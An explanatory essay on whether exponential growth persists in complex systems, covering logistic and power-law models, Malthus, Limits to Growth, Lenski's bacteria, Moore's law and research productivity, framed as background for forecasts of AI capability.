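# Whether exponential growth lasts in complex systems, and what that implies for forecasts of AI capability

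## What is exponential growth, and what is claimed about it?

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so each doubling takes the same time as the one before. Bacteria in fresh broth grow this way for some hours, and money grows this way for as long as it earns fixed compound interest. Some measures of AI ability have also risen at roughly constant percentage rates. One is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Some people argue that every exponential in a finite world eventually flattens, and that AI progress will therefore flatten too. Others agree that exponentials end but deny that we can infer from this when AI progress will flatten. The blogger Scott Alexander argues for this second view in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*.

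### The equation and its neighbours

Let y be the size of whatever is growing, t the time and k the growth rate. Exponential growth follows from a single assumption, that the speed of growth is proportional to the size already reached:

dy/dt = ky

In the equation dy/dt = ky, dy/dt is the amount that y gains per unit of time. The solution is y = y₀e^(kt), where y₀ is the starting size and e is about 2.718. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the textbook case of an animal population, where k is the birth rate minus the death rate. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by k, or about 0.69/k. If k is 7% a year, y doubles about every ten years and grows to about 1,100 times its starting size in a century.

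Linear growth adds the same amount each year instead of the same percentage. A quantity that starts by growing 7% a year and keeps adding that same amount is only 8 times its original size after a century. Power-law growth lies between linear and exponential growth, with the quantity rising as a fixed power of time, such as its square or cube. A cubic curve that also starts at 7% a year reaches about 37 times its original size in a century. Both linear and power-law growth continue forever, but their percentage rate falls, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

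An exponential and a cubic look much alike on ordinary axes, since both curve upward. The corner where an exponential seems to "take off" depends on how far the chart extends, and no moment on the curve is special. On a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios, an exponential is a straight line, while linear and power-law growth bend downward. Epidemiologists use the same test on outbreaks. *Is it growing exponentially fast?* (Chowell and Viboud, 2016) treats a straight line through several successive generations of infection as a sign of exponential growth, and a downward bend as a sign of slower growth.

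*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) finds that, across countries and periods, total factor productivity rises linearly. Total factor productivity is the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, and growth economists have long assumed that it rises exponentially.

### Growth under a ceiling

The standard equation for growth that meets a limit is the logistic equation:

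dy/dt = ky(1 − y/L)

L is the ceiling, which ecologists call the carrying capacity. The term in brackets slows growth as y rises. OpenStax's *Population growth and regulation* explains that this term is the fraction of the carrying capacity still available for growth. The right-hand side multiplies out to ky − ky²/L, an exponential growth term minus a crowding term. Ord describes the crowding term as starting very small and eventually dominating. The result is an S-curve, which looks almost exponential at first, then slows and levels off at L.

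The ceiling barely slows growth early on. When y is at 1% of the ceiling, the bracket equals 0.99, so growth still runs at 99% of its initial percentage rate. The inflection point, where the curve stops steepening and begins to flatten, comes at half the ceiling. The time needed to reach it follows from the ratio of the used part of the ceiling to the unused part, y/(L − y), which in logistic growth rises exactly exponentially at rate k. This ratio is 1/99 when y is at 1% of the ceiling and 1 at the inflection point, so it has to grow 99-fold. That takes about 6.6 doubling times, or about 66 years at 7% a year.

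If a forecaster at the 1% mark ignores the ceiling and extends the exponential, nearly all of the error comes late. When the true curve reaches 10% of the ceiling, the forecast is at 11%, an error too small to detect in most real data. At the inflection point, the true curve is at 50% of the ceiling and the forecast is at 99%. After another 6.6 doubling times, the true curve reaches 99% of the ceiling and the forecast is 98 times the ceiling.

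The inflection point is also a poor sign of when the slowdown began, because the percentage growth rate has been falling from the start and has already halved by then. Two people can plot the same numbers and disagree about whether growth is slowing, because the curve flattens well before the inflection point on logarithmic axes but keeps steepening until then on ordinary axes.

The smooth approach to L is an idealisation. According to OpenStax, growing populations often overshoot the carrying capacity, then deaths exceed births and the population falls back to that level or below it. Most then fluctuate around it.

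### Complex systems and feedback

A complex system, such as a forest, an economy or a field of research, has many parts that act on one another. Its growth depends on feedback, which is the effect of its present state on its later growth. Feedback is reinforcing when more of a quantity makes it grow faster, as when a larger population produces more inventions for everyone to copy. It is balancing when more of the quantity makes it grow more slowly, as when animals compete for the same food.

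Plain exponential growth involves the simplest kind of reinforcing feedback, such as more bacteria having more offspring. It doesn't require the bacteria to interact. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, repeats an old observation that if two separate populations each grow at a given percentage rate, their total grows at that rate too. The percentage rate is therefore the same at any size. If the parts interact, by competing or by copying, the rate changes with size because a larger system has more of these interactions.

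Even the growth rate is hard to determine in a real population. Deveau, Karsten and Teismann (2018), in *The modellers' encounter with ecological theory*, examined counts of mites on apple trees. Early in the season the mites had no significant shortage of anything, but their numbers still rose and fell in waves as successive generations hatched and matured. Growth then slowed and stopped after roughly 20 to 50 days. A simple exponential fitted to the first 30 days gave a growth rate of 11.6% a day, or a doubling every six days. Fitted to the first 70 days, it gave 3.3% a day, or a doubling every three weeks. Such a fit produces a rate whether or not the population is growing exponentially. Whether growth is exponential also depends partly on what one counts. In classical demography, a total that weights each mite by the offspring it can still be expected to contribute would grow exponentially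 from the first day, but the plain head count generally does not.

### When the feedback is weaker or stronger

A more general equation covers most of the cases above with one extra number, the power p:

dy/dt = k × y^p

The percentage growth rate is now k × y^(p−1). If p is below 1, this rate falls as y grows. If p is exactly 1, the rate doesn't depend on y, and growth is exponential. If p is above 1, the rate rises as y grows, and growth is hyperbolic, which means the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord goes through these cases, including linear growth at p = 0 and quadratic growth at p = 1/2. The table gives some values for a quantity that starts at size 1 and grows at first by 7% a year.

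| p | Kind of growth | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Size after 10 years | Size after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | linear | 2 | 1.7 | 8 |
| 2/3 | power law (cubic) | 1.26 | 1.9 | 37 |
| 0.9 | power law (tenth power) | 1.07 | 1.97 | about 200 |
| 1 | exponential | 1 | 2.01 | about 1,100 |
| 1.1 | hyperbolic | 0.93 | 2.07 | about 170,000 |
| 2 | hyperbolic | 0.5 | 3.3 | infinite in year 14 |

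After ten years, the values in the rows for 0.9, 1 and 1.1 are within a few percent of one another. After a century they differ by a factor of more than 800, and the row for 1.1 reaches infinity around year 143. Exact exponential growth is therefore a boundary case between slower and faster kinds of growth, and a system can depart from it in either direction. Ord notes that economists call it a "knife-edge" solution.

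Epidemics provide examples of growth with p below 1. Chowell and Viboud report estimates of p above 0.85 for the Bombay plague of 1905 and the 1918 influenza in San Francisco, about 0.5 for HIV/AIDS in Japan, and a mean of about 0.6 for Ebola across districts of West Africa, where single districts ranged from near 0.1 to near 1. They also simulated 500 outbreaks with p = 0.96, fitted an exponential to the first three generations of infection, and forecast the next three. The forecasts went wrong within those few generations. In a hand calculation with their settings but no random noise, an exponential drawn through the first case and the total on day 15 overshoots the total on day 30 by a factor of about 2.6. A curve with p below 1 falls ever further behind an exponential without levelling off, so this error arises even when growth has no ceiling.

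The long history of the human economy falls on the upper side. Roodman fitted a version of the equation, with random shocks added, to estimates of gross world product since 10,000 BCE, and his preferred value of p is 1.55. With that value, world output reaches infinity, in a median year of 2047. Roodman does not take this literally and offers other readings, including that output may yet increase greatly, or that the system may collapse if growth undermines some resource it needs.

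World population is the best-known case, because the date on which it was predicted to become infinite has just passed. In 1960, when population was doubling about every 30 years, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 24 historical estimates of it. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, recounts that their formula predicted a doubling time of five years in 2016 and six months in late 2025, and an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. With p close to 2, as in their fit, each doubling takes half the remaining time. The exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way.

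The percentage rate of population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out, but the population itself didn't visibly depart from the formula's curve until the 1990s, a generation later. Von Foerster did not expect the population to become infinite. According to Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, he thought that social, biological or ecological limits would come to act as a "people-stat", a sort of thermostat for population, which is a form of balancing feedback.

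Researchers disagree about whether a formula that reaches infinity at a finite date is useful. *Power law behaviour in the saturation regime of fatality curves*, a study of COVID-19 deaths, rules out powers above 1 from the start as unreasonable for an epidemic and mathematically unacceptable. Ord argues that, for growth in general, a model may fit well over a limited period, and that the infinity only marks a date before which something left out of the model must take over. Ord's view seems better for forecasting, since exponential models also fail when extended far enough and are still used.

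The knife-edge argument would be strong if p were random, but some mechanisms keep p at 1, as when bacteria divide independently of their neighbours. The argument also assumes that feedback takes the form of a power of y. Ord points out that dy/dt = y × log(y) grows faster than any exponential but doesn't reach infinity in finite time. Near-exponential growth also occurs where theory gives little reason to expect it. Income per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, and Roodman finds no straightforward explanation for this steadiness. Exponential growth is therefore neither the natural default nor a freak occurrence, and a forecaster needs a reason to expect it in a given system.

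### Three claims that people run together

People arguing about AI often conflate three claims, which need quite different evidence: that no exponential growth lasts forever, that most exponential growth is short-lived, and that the exponential growth in AI capability will end soon.

Both sides accept that no exponential lasts forever. This follows from the finite supply of matter and energy, at least for anything that uses them up. But it is almost useless for predicting when growth will end, because it is true however high the ceiling is. In the logistic equation, a ceiling ten times as high delays the inflection point by about 3.3 doubling times, and one a thousand times as high delays it by about ten. It also doesn't determine how growth ends. Growth can flatten into an S-curve, but a population can also overshoot and shrink, and a system with p below 1 can slow down indefinitely without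 approaching any level.

The claim that most exponentials are short is a generalisation about past cases, and only a count can settle it. There is some support for it in ecology. Populations with unlimited resources are very uncommon in nature, according to the textbook chapter *Exponential and Logistic Population Growth*, and the apple-tree mite population stopped growing within a season. But the result of a count would depend on how duration is measured. The mites' growth was brief in days, yet it lasted between three and eight doublings at their early rate. The result would also depend on which cases are included. Cases in the Ebola districts with p far below 1 never grew exponentially, so one count would exclude those districts and another would include them as the shortest exponentials of all.

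Supporting the claim that a particular system's exponential growth will end soon requires either an estimate of its ceiling and how close the system is to it, or a measured fall in its percentage growth rate that is too large to be noise. The fact that matter and energy are finite provides neither. A count of past cases provides a starting probability if the system resembles those cases. Refuting the claim requires more evidence than a straight line on a logarithmic chart, because the early part of an S-curve looks the same.

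"Soon" also needs a unit, such as years or doubling times. A quantity at 1% of its ceiling is 6.6 doubling times from its inflection point. That is about 66 years if it doubles every ten years, and a little over two years if it doubles every four months. In both cases, it grows fiftyfold before reaching that point.

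## Why does exponential growth usually stop?

### How much time a finite limit leaves

A typical bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram. If it and all its descendants divided every 20 minutes, they would weigh as much as the Earth after about 132 doublings, or 44 hours. Bacteria build themselves from the matter around them, so the doubling must stop before then.

The time left before any limit follows from the exponential formula. If a quantity of size y grows at rate k, it reaches the limit L after a time T for which ye^(kT) = L. Solving for T gives

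T = ln(L/y)/k

T depends only on the logarithm of the limit's height, so a limit 1,000 times as high adds ln(1,000)/k to T, or about ten doubling times, as it does in the logistic equation. A thousand Earths would feed the bacteria for only another 3 hours and 20 minutes. The growth rate has a stronger effect, since halving k doubles T.

This calculation gives the latest time at which growth at that rate could end, but it may end much earlier. Bacteria in a litre of broth stop multiplying after about 40 doublings, or 13 hours, when together they weigh roughly a gram. That is 92 doublings before they would reach the Earth's mass. A forecaster who knows only that growth must end can't tell which limit will apply first, or whether growth will flatten smoothly, stop abruptly or collapse, because that depends on the limit.

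### Shared resources

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), the English economist Thomas Malthus argued that an unchecked population would double every 25 years, while farmers could at best add a fixed amount to the harvest in the same time. After 225 years there would be 512 times as many people but only ten times as much food. Hunger, disease and late marriage would therefore limit the population to what the land could feed.

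In 1838, the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst turned this idea into the logistic equation by assuming that each additional person leaves a little less for everyone else. He calculated a ceiling of 6.6 million people for Belgium in 1845, and 9.4 million two years later after changing his assumptions. Belgium now has nearly 12 million people, so Verhulst could not find the ceiling from the early data.

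The logistic equation suits a resource that renews itself, such as a yearly harvest. A nonrenewable resource, such as a mineral deposit, runs out sooner than its size suggests when use is growing. If the deposit would last R years at today's rate of use, and use grows at rate k, it lasts ln(1 + kR)/k years. If use grows by 7% a year, a thousand years' supply lasts about 61 years, and ten thousand years' supply lasts about 94.

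### The scarcest input

Growth usually needs several inputs. In the 1840s, the German chemist Justus von Liebig popularised the rule that the scarcest nutrient determines how much a crop grows. If a field has enough nitrogen for eight tonnes of wheat but only enough phosphorus for five, it yields five tonnes, and extra nitrogen adds nothing. Suppose a farmer keeps doubling the nitrogen while the phosphorus stays fixed. The yield doubles too, until phosphorus becomes the scarcest nutrient, and then the yield stops rising. A forecaster who saw only the earlier yields could not predict when this would happen. Training an AI model likewise takes chips, electric power and data together.

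Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, describes a more gradual version of the same problem. Suppose that engineers can speed up the work that takes 95% of a program's running time, but not the other 5%. If they make the first part s times faster, the whole program becomes faster by a factor of

1/(0.05 + 0.95/s)

This factor is 6.9 when s is 10 and 19.6 when s is 1,000, and it never reaches 20. If the engineers double s every year, the speed of the whole program follows a logistic curve exactly, with a ceiling at 20 times the original speed and an inflection point at 10 times. Unlike Verhulst, they can calculate the ceiling in advance, because they can measure the 5% directly.

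### Upkeep

A growing system also has to maintain what it has already built. In 2001, the physicist Geoffrey West and the biologists James Brown and Brian Enquist published a model of how animals grow. An animal's energy supply rises with roughly the 3/4 power of its mass, but the energy it needs for upkeep rises in proportion to its mass. Growth uses the difference:

dm/dt = am^(3/4) − bm

Here m is the animal's mass, and a and b are constants for the species. An animal that becomes 16 times heavier has 8 times the energy supply and 16 times the upkeep. Upkeep takes half of the animal's energy at 1/16 of its adult mass and all of it at full size. The animal then has no energy left for growth, so it stops growing even if food is unlimited.

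Machines and buildings wear out, and in an economy that only adds more of the same machines, each new one raises output by less than the one before. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* explains that to keep its growth rate, such an economy would have to reinvest a larger share of its output every year, until the required share passed 100%.

### Delayed feedback and *The Limits to Growth*

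If a limit takes time to affect growth, the system can overshoot it. If a quantity keeps growing at rate k for τ years after passing its limit, it reaches e^(kτ) times the limit. At 7% a year, a ten-year delay takes it to about twice the limit.

In 1948, the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson added a delay of this kind to the logistic equation by making the effect of crowding depend on the population's size some time earlier. The population then levels off smoothly only if the delay is shorter than about half the population's early doubling time. With a longer delay, the population overshoots and oscillates before settling, and if the delay exceeds about 2.3 doubling times, it never settles. The same delay is therefore more likely to cause overshoot in a system that grows faster.

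An overshoot does lasting harm if it destroys the resource itself. In 1944, the US Coast Guard put 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island, off Alaska. The reindeer ate lichen, which takes decades to grow back, and by 1963 the herd numbered about 6,000. Three years later, after a hard winter, 42 were left.

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) warned that the world economy was heading for a similar end. It used a computer model called World3, in which two reinforcing feedbacks drive growth. More people have more children, and more factories make more goods for investment in further factories. Pollution, limits on farmland and the depletion of minerals and fuels work against both, often after long delays. The book concluded that, if the trends of the time continued, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, and that the most probable result was a sudden, uncontrollable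 decline in population and industry.

*The Limits to Growth* ran its model under different assumptions, and collapse was hard to avoid. In the standard run, resource depletion causes the collapse. With twice the resources, growth continues for longer and pollution causes the collapse instead. In another run, population stays constant after 1975, but industrial capital keeps growing exponentially until resources run down and industry collapses. Warm (2026), in *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, puts the peak of industrial output at 2010 in the standard run and at 2025 with doubled resources. The delay is only 15 years, as expected from the formula for T, in which doubling the limit adds one doubling time.

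Turner compared these scenarios with real data in 2008 and again in 2012, and both times found that the standard run fitted best, according to *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023). Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison with a later version of World3 and the data available in 2019. Her *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (Club of Rome, 2021) reports that two other scenarios fitted best. One assumes doubled resources and ends in collapse, while the other assumes extraordinary technical progress and ends in a moderate decline.

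These comparisons are weaker evidence for a collapse than they seem. Herrington notes that several variables don't differ much between scenarios until after 2020, so the data mostly confirm the rise that all the scenarios share. Nebel and colleagues calculated an overall error of 0.33 for the standard run and 0.35 for the run with twice the resources, so half a century of data is barely enough to tell the two runs apart.

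Nebel and colleagues also adjusted the model's parameters to fit the data better. The adjusted model still collapses, between 2024 and 2030, although they warn that the timing of the peak is unreliable. Warm, who supports the model, wrote that the slump it implied for 2025 or earlier had not occurred by January 2026. He blamed data distorted by the pandemic, raised the estimate of resources by about a fifth and obtained a peak at around the present. *Global Industrial Production Picked Up in 2026Q1* (Gweder and Silungwe, 2026), a data brief from the International Monetary Fund, reports that world industrial production rose by 0.5% in that quarter. One quarter of growth can't refute a forecast of decline this century, but the forecast is hard to test if modellers can move its date by adjusting a stock of resources that nobody can measure.

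### Raising the limit

Economists responded to *The Limits to Growth* within a year. Robert Solow argued in 1973 that scarcity raises the price of a resource, which leads people to use less of it or replace it, as Pueyo (2019) recounts in *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation*. Substitution can remove a particular limit, and Pueyo gives an example involving pollution. Under the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, manufacturers stopped using the CFC gases that damage the ozone layer and found replacements without major disruption.

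Efficiency gains let output grow faster than resource use. In Pueyo's model, costs fall as producers gain experience, and they fall by perhaps another 1% a year because of advances made elsewhere. Pueyo assumes that the energy needed per unit of output would fall in the same way if prices reflected energy use. Suppose that output grows by 3% a year and that each doubling of cumulative output cuts the energy per unit by 20%, on top of the 1% annual fall. Energy use then grows by only about 1% a year, so it takes three times as long to reach any given limit. This can delay the limit more than a much larger supply would. If energy use starts at 1% of the limit, tripling the time adds about 13 doubling times at the original rate, while a supply 1,000 times as large adds ten.

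Pueyo argues that greater efficiency only postpones the end of growth, because every physical process needs some minimum of energy. Near that minimum, energy use again has to grow as fast as output. This is correct for a fixed mix of goods, which the model assumes. But people may shift their spending toward things that need little energy, and the minimum may be far away. The reply to *The Limits to Growth* is therefore enough to reject any fixed date for the end of growth derived from today's known resources. However, it depends on a continuing supply of substitutes and improvements, which come largely from research.

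### The rising cost of new ideas

Research also matters to growth because any number of factories can use the same design at once, while each factory needs its own machines. The economist Paul Romer showed that ideas can therefore keep an economy growing when adding machines alone no longer would. In many models that build on Romer's, a constant number of researchers produces constant exponential growth.

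Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested that assumption. They divided growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If the models are right, research productivity should stay constant. To count researchers, the team divided spending on research and development by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of such workers the money could have hired.

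The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The paper treats this growth rate, about 35% a year, as constant from 1971 to 2014. Over the same period, the effective number of researchers at about 40 chip and equipment companies rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. The factor depends on which spending one counts, and ranges from 8 to 26 in the paper's other industry-wide versions. In all of them, research effort had to grow exponentially to keep the number of transistors on a chip growing at a steady exponential rate.

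Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity was falling almost everywhere else they looked. In the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has, if anything, slowed. The table gives some of their results. The last column is β, the percentage by which research productivity falls for each 1% of progress already made.

| Area | Period | Change in research productivity per year | β |
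|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields (two measures) | 1969–2009 | −9.9% and −6.2% | 7.2 and 4.5 |
| Cotton yields (two measures) | 1969–2009 | −3.4% and +1.3% | 2.5 and −0.9 |
| Sales of US companies | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |

Chips have a low β despite the fast fall in research productivity, because each improvement made the next only slightly harder. The industry made so many improvements that the difficulty still accumulated quickly. The number of transistors doubled about five times for every doubling of research effort. Research productivity does not always fall steadily. One of the cotton measures shows no decline, and in cancer research productivity rose for about a decade after 1975 before it fell.

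Some economists dispute what these figures mean. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* calls it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. Chips had become about 32 million times denser since the early 1970s, so the next doubling unsurprisingly takes far more people than the first. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

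Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, counted ideas directly, using the patents of all US firms over 45 years. They found that the average number of patents per unit of research spending has risen, but firms' growth, adjusted for growth in their patents, has fallen. Asterisk reports that breakthrough patents (those that differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones) per research dollar have tripled since 1977. Its explanation is that markets have become worse at rewarding innovative firms.

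Both sets of findings could be true even if nothing is wrong with the markets. If each patent adds a fixed amount to productivity instead of a fixed percentage, a steady flow of patents produces linear growth, which is the pattern Philippon found for total factor productivity. The dispute matters for policy, since governments may be able to repair markets but can't make nature simpler. It matters less for whether exponential growth lasts, because under either explanation growth held steady only while research effort grew. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, Clancy finds considerable agreement about the data.

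Research effort is also limited. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep its economic growth constant. If one worker in a hundred does research today and the workforce stays the same size, then by the formula for T, every worker would be a researcher in about 86 years.

Growth still wouldn't stop at that point. In Bloom and colleagues' equation, a constant research effort makes the level of technology A grow in proportion to A^(1−β), which is the general growth equation dy/dt = k × y^p with p = 1 − β. For chips p is 0.8, so growth follows a power law with no ceiling. The equation implies that if the industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, the number of transistors per chip would have risen about a thousandfold by 2014, instead of about three-millionfold.

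## How long has exponential growth lasted in practice?

Some quantities have grown roughly exponentially for more than a century, but outside information technology, few well-documented ones have doubled more than about six times at a steady rate.

The number of doublings in a record matters more than its length in years for telling whether growth was exponential. Suppose a quantity grows exponentially, and someone draws a straight line from its first recorded value to its last. Halfway through the record, the line is only 6% too high if the quantity has doubled once, and 25% too high if it has doubled twice. After four doublings, the line is at more than double the true value. If a record contains only one doubling, we can't tell exponential from linear growth unless the data are very precise, even if the record covers a century.

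The table gives approximate counts for some well-known cases. For prices, each halving counts as a doubling.

| Quantity | Period | Years | Doublings | Percentage growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria in a laboratory flask | one day | less than 0.01 | 6.6 | steady until the sugar runs out |
| Fitness of the same bacteria | 60,000 generations | 25 | 0.8 | fell from the start |
| Scientific publications, running total | 1675–2018 | 343 | 20 | varied between 2.9% and 5.6% |
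| US income per person | 1820–2020 | 200 | 5 | fairly steady |
| Price of coal | about 1860–2010 | 150 | 0 | no trend |
| Price of solar modules | 1956–2013 | 57 | 11 | slower after 1980 |
| Computing per dollar | 1890–1999 | 109 | 36 | rose |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 43 | 22 | fairly steady |

### Bacteria and their fitness

The biologist Richard Lenski has kept twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* growing in his laboratory since 1988. Every day, as he explains in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, 1% of each population goes into a flask of fresh medium, where the cells double about 6.6 times before the glucose runs out. The surviving lineages have gone through more than 60,000 generations, but only because someone supplies new glucose every day, and no population has ever grown beyond what its flask can support.

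Lenski's experiment is better known for what it revealed about fitness. To measure fitness, his team mixes evolved bacteria with a reference strain and compares how fast the two grow. Twenty years earlier, according to the review *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, a biologist might have expected the bacteria to reach their best possible fitness within a few thousand generations. In 2013, Michael Wiser and colleagues tested this idea on data from the first 50,000 generations. They fitted one curve with a ceiling and one without:

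w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4,431)

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

Here w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations. The first curve levels off at 1.70, while the second, a power law, has no upper limit.

Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories in the long-term evolution*, then checked both curves against another 10,000 generations. They ran more than 1,100 competitions with samples from nine of the populations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the curve with a ceiling predicted a fitness gain of 1.3% and the power law predicted 3.9%. The bacteria gained 5.1%. In an earlier test, Wiser's team had fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations. The power law predicted the later gains accurately, and the curve with a ceiling predicted too little.

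Fitness has therefore followed neither an exponential nor an S-curve. By the power-law formula, it rose by about 26% in the first 2,000 generations and by another 37% over the next 58,000. Reaching double the ancestor's level would take about 286,000 generations, or well over a century. In the general growth equation dy/dt = k × y^p, this corresponds to a p of about −9.5, compared with 1 for an exponential. The data are also consistent with a ceiling far above the present level.

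The result also holds when fitness is measured differently. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, reanalysed the data with fitness measured per generation and per daily cycle, and the power law fitted slightly better both times. With the per-generation measure, it explained 70.1% of the variation, compared with 68.2% for the curve with a ceiling. The successful predictions are stronger evidence for the power law than this difference in fit.

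### Scientific publications

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price argued that science could not keep growing exponentially, because society has only so many people and so much money to put into research. He expected its growth to follow an S-curve.

*Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) fitted growth curves to the running total of publications in four large databases, up to 2018. A single exponential of 4.1% a year, which doubles every 17.3 years, fitted the total better than a logistic curve did. For the physical and technical sciences alone, the logistic curve fitted slightly better. But a series of exponentials with different rates fitted far better than either single curve. The total for all publications grew by 2.9% a year until the early nineteenth century, 5.6% until 1881, 3.8% until 1952 and 5.1% after that. It doubled only four to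 six times in each period.

The slowdown Price predicted had thus not arrived by 2018, after nearly four more doublings. However, a slowdown shows up only gradually in a running total, because the total includes everything scientists published in earlier centuries. If the number of new publications per year had stopped rising in 2008, the total would still have grown by more than 3% in 2018.

Price's reasoning may still be sound even though the slowdown is late. Bornmann and colleagues cite a study of over 40,000 scientists by Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière, which found that papers per scientist have not risen after adjusting for co-authorship. The growth in papers came from more scientists. As with the research behind Moore's law, output grew exponentially because the input did, and the supply of people is limited.

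The history before 1900 is much less certain. An earlier study with the same main title, *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann and Mutz, 2014), estimated early growth from the references in later papers. It found three phases, each with about three times the growth rate of the one before, starting from less than 1% a year. On those figures, science grew faster than exponentially. In the later study, growth sped up, slowed down and sped up again. Both accounts of the early history are uncertain, because references leave out publications that nobody cited and databases cover old literature poorly.

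### Technologies

The broadest evidence for lasting exponentials comes from technology. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) collected performance data for 28 kinds of technology and found that performance grew roughly exponentially in all of them. The growth rates ranged from about 3% to 65% a year (Basnet and Magee, 2016, *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*), so performance doubled about every 23 years in the slowest case and every 13 months in the fastest.

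A good exponential fit is weaker evidence of exponential growth for the slow technologies than for the fast ones. Thirty years of growth at 3% a year is only 1.3 doublings, and a straight line on ordinary axes would fit almost as well. At 65% a year, the same period contains 28 doublings, and no straight line would come close to fitting the data.

Basnet and Magee propose an explanation for why technologies improve exponentially and why their rates differ. In their account, inventors combine existing ideas into new ones, so a larger stock of ideas gives them more to combine, and the stock grows in proportion to its size. How much this helps a technology depends partly on how strongly its parts affect one another. An engineer who changes one part of an engine often has to redesign several others, while the parts of a computer chip are easier to improve separately. Information technology has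 had the longest runs of doublings, as their explanation would lead us to expect.

The well-known S-curves of technology mostly describe the number of users rather than performance. Benson and Magee (2018), in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making*, separate the number of users, which follows an S-curve, from performance, which they treat as exponential. The number of users has to level off when nearly everyone who wants the product has it, but that is no reason for performance to level off at the same time.

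*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) examined costs instead of performance, starting with 66 technologies. In 13 of these, costs did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years with no trend, and the cost of nuclear electricity has risen. Solar modules became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013, but the decline slowed. Their price halved about every four years before 1980 and about every seven years afterwards.

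Farmer and Lafond list the average rate of decline and the length of the record for the 53 technologies whose costs fell, and the number of halvings can be calculated from these. The median record covers about 15 years and 1.4 halvings. In 47 of the 53 cases, the cost halved fewer than three times. The six exceptions are transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes, DNA sequencing and solar modules, with between about 5 and 27 halvings each. Most of these records are therefore too short to show that the decline was exponential rather than merely steady.

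### Computers and Moore's law

Computing power per dollar has doubled enough times to test whether its growth rate stayed constant, and the rate increased. *What Next?*, a lecture by the computer scientist Jim Gray (1999), divides the history into three periods. Computing power per dollar doubled every seven years from 1890 to about 1960, every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and every year after that. This adds up to about 36 doublings by 1999, the most of any case in the table.

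In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested this acceleration statistically using six measures of storage, data transmission and computing speed, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. In all six, they rejected a constant percentage growth rate because doubling times had become shorter. A hyperbolic curve and two exponentials joined at a single break both fitted well, and there was not enough data to tell which was right. The estimated dates at which the hyperbolic curves reach infinity were too uncertain to be meaningful.

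Nagy and colleagues used other researchers' database, published in 2006, so their data could cover little of the slowdown in clock speeds that began around 2005. Until then, according to *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (Zhang, 2022), each new generation of chips ran at a clock speed about 40% higher than the last, and better designs improved performance by about as much again. Together, these doubled processor performance every two years, or a thousandfold in twenty years. Then clock speeds almost stopped rising, and manufacturers began putting several processors on each chip instead, but software can't always divide its work among them.

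Growth in transistor density has slowed too. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted in 1965 that density would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. Zhang puts the doubling time at more than three years by 2022. He proposes that the logarithm of density rises in proportion to t/ln(t), where t is the number of years since 1943, so that growth keeps slowing but density never reaches a ceiling. This formula seems to understate the slowdown. Its growth rate falls by only about a fifth between 1965 and 2022, whereas the doubling times Zhang lists imply a fall of about two-thirds.

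Economists who count transistors per chip get a different answer. At the constant growth rate that Bloom and colleagues used, the count doubled about 22 times between 1971 and 2014. Zhang objects that this count overstates the industry's progress, because chips have become larger and some packages contain several pieces of silicon. Both measures are called Moore's law, so the claims that it has lasted fifty years and that it slowed long ago may both be right.

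### Incomes and productivity

Income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year for some 150 years. Economists often treat this as the standard example of steady exponential growth, and it is one of the longest-lasting cases known, but it amounts to only a little over four doublings. In the United States, income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, which is about five doublings.

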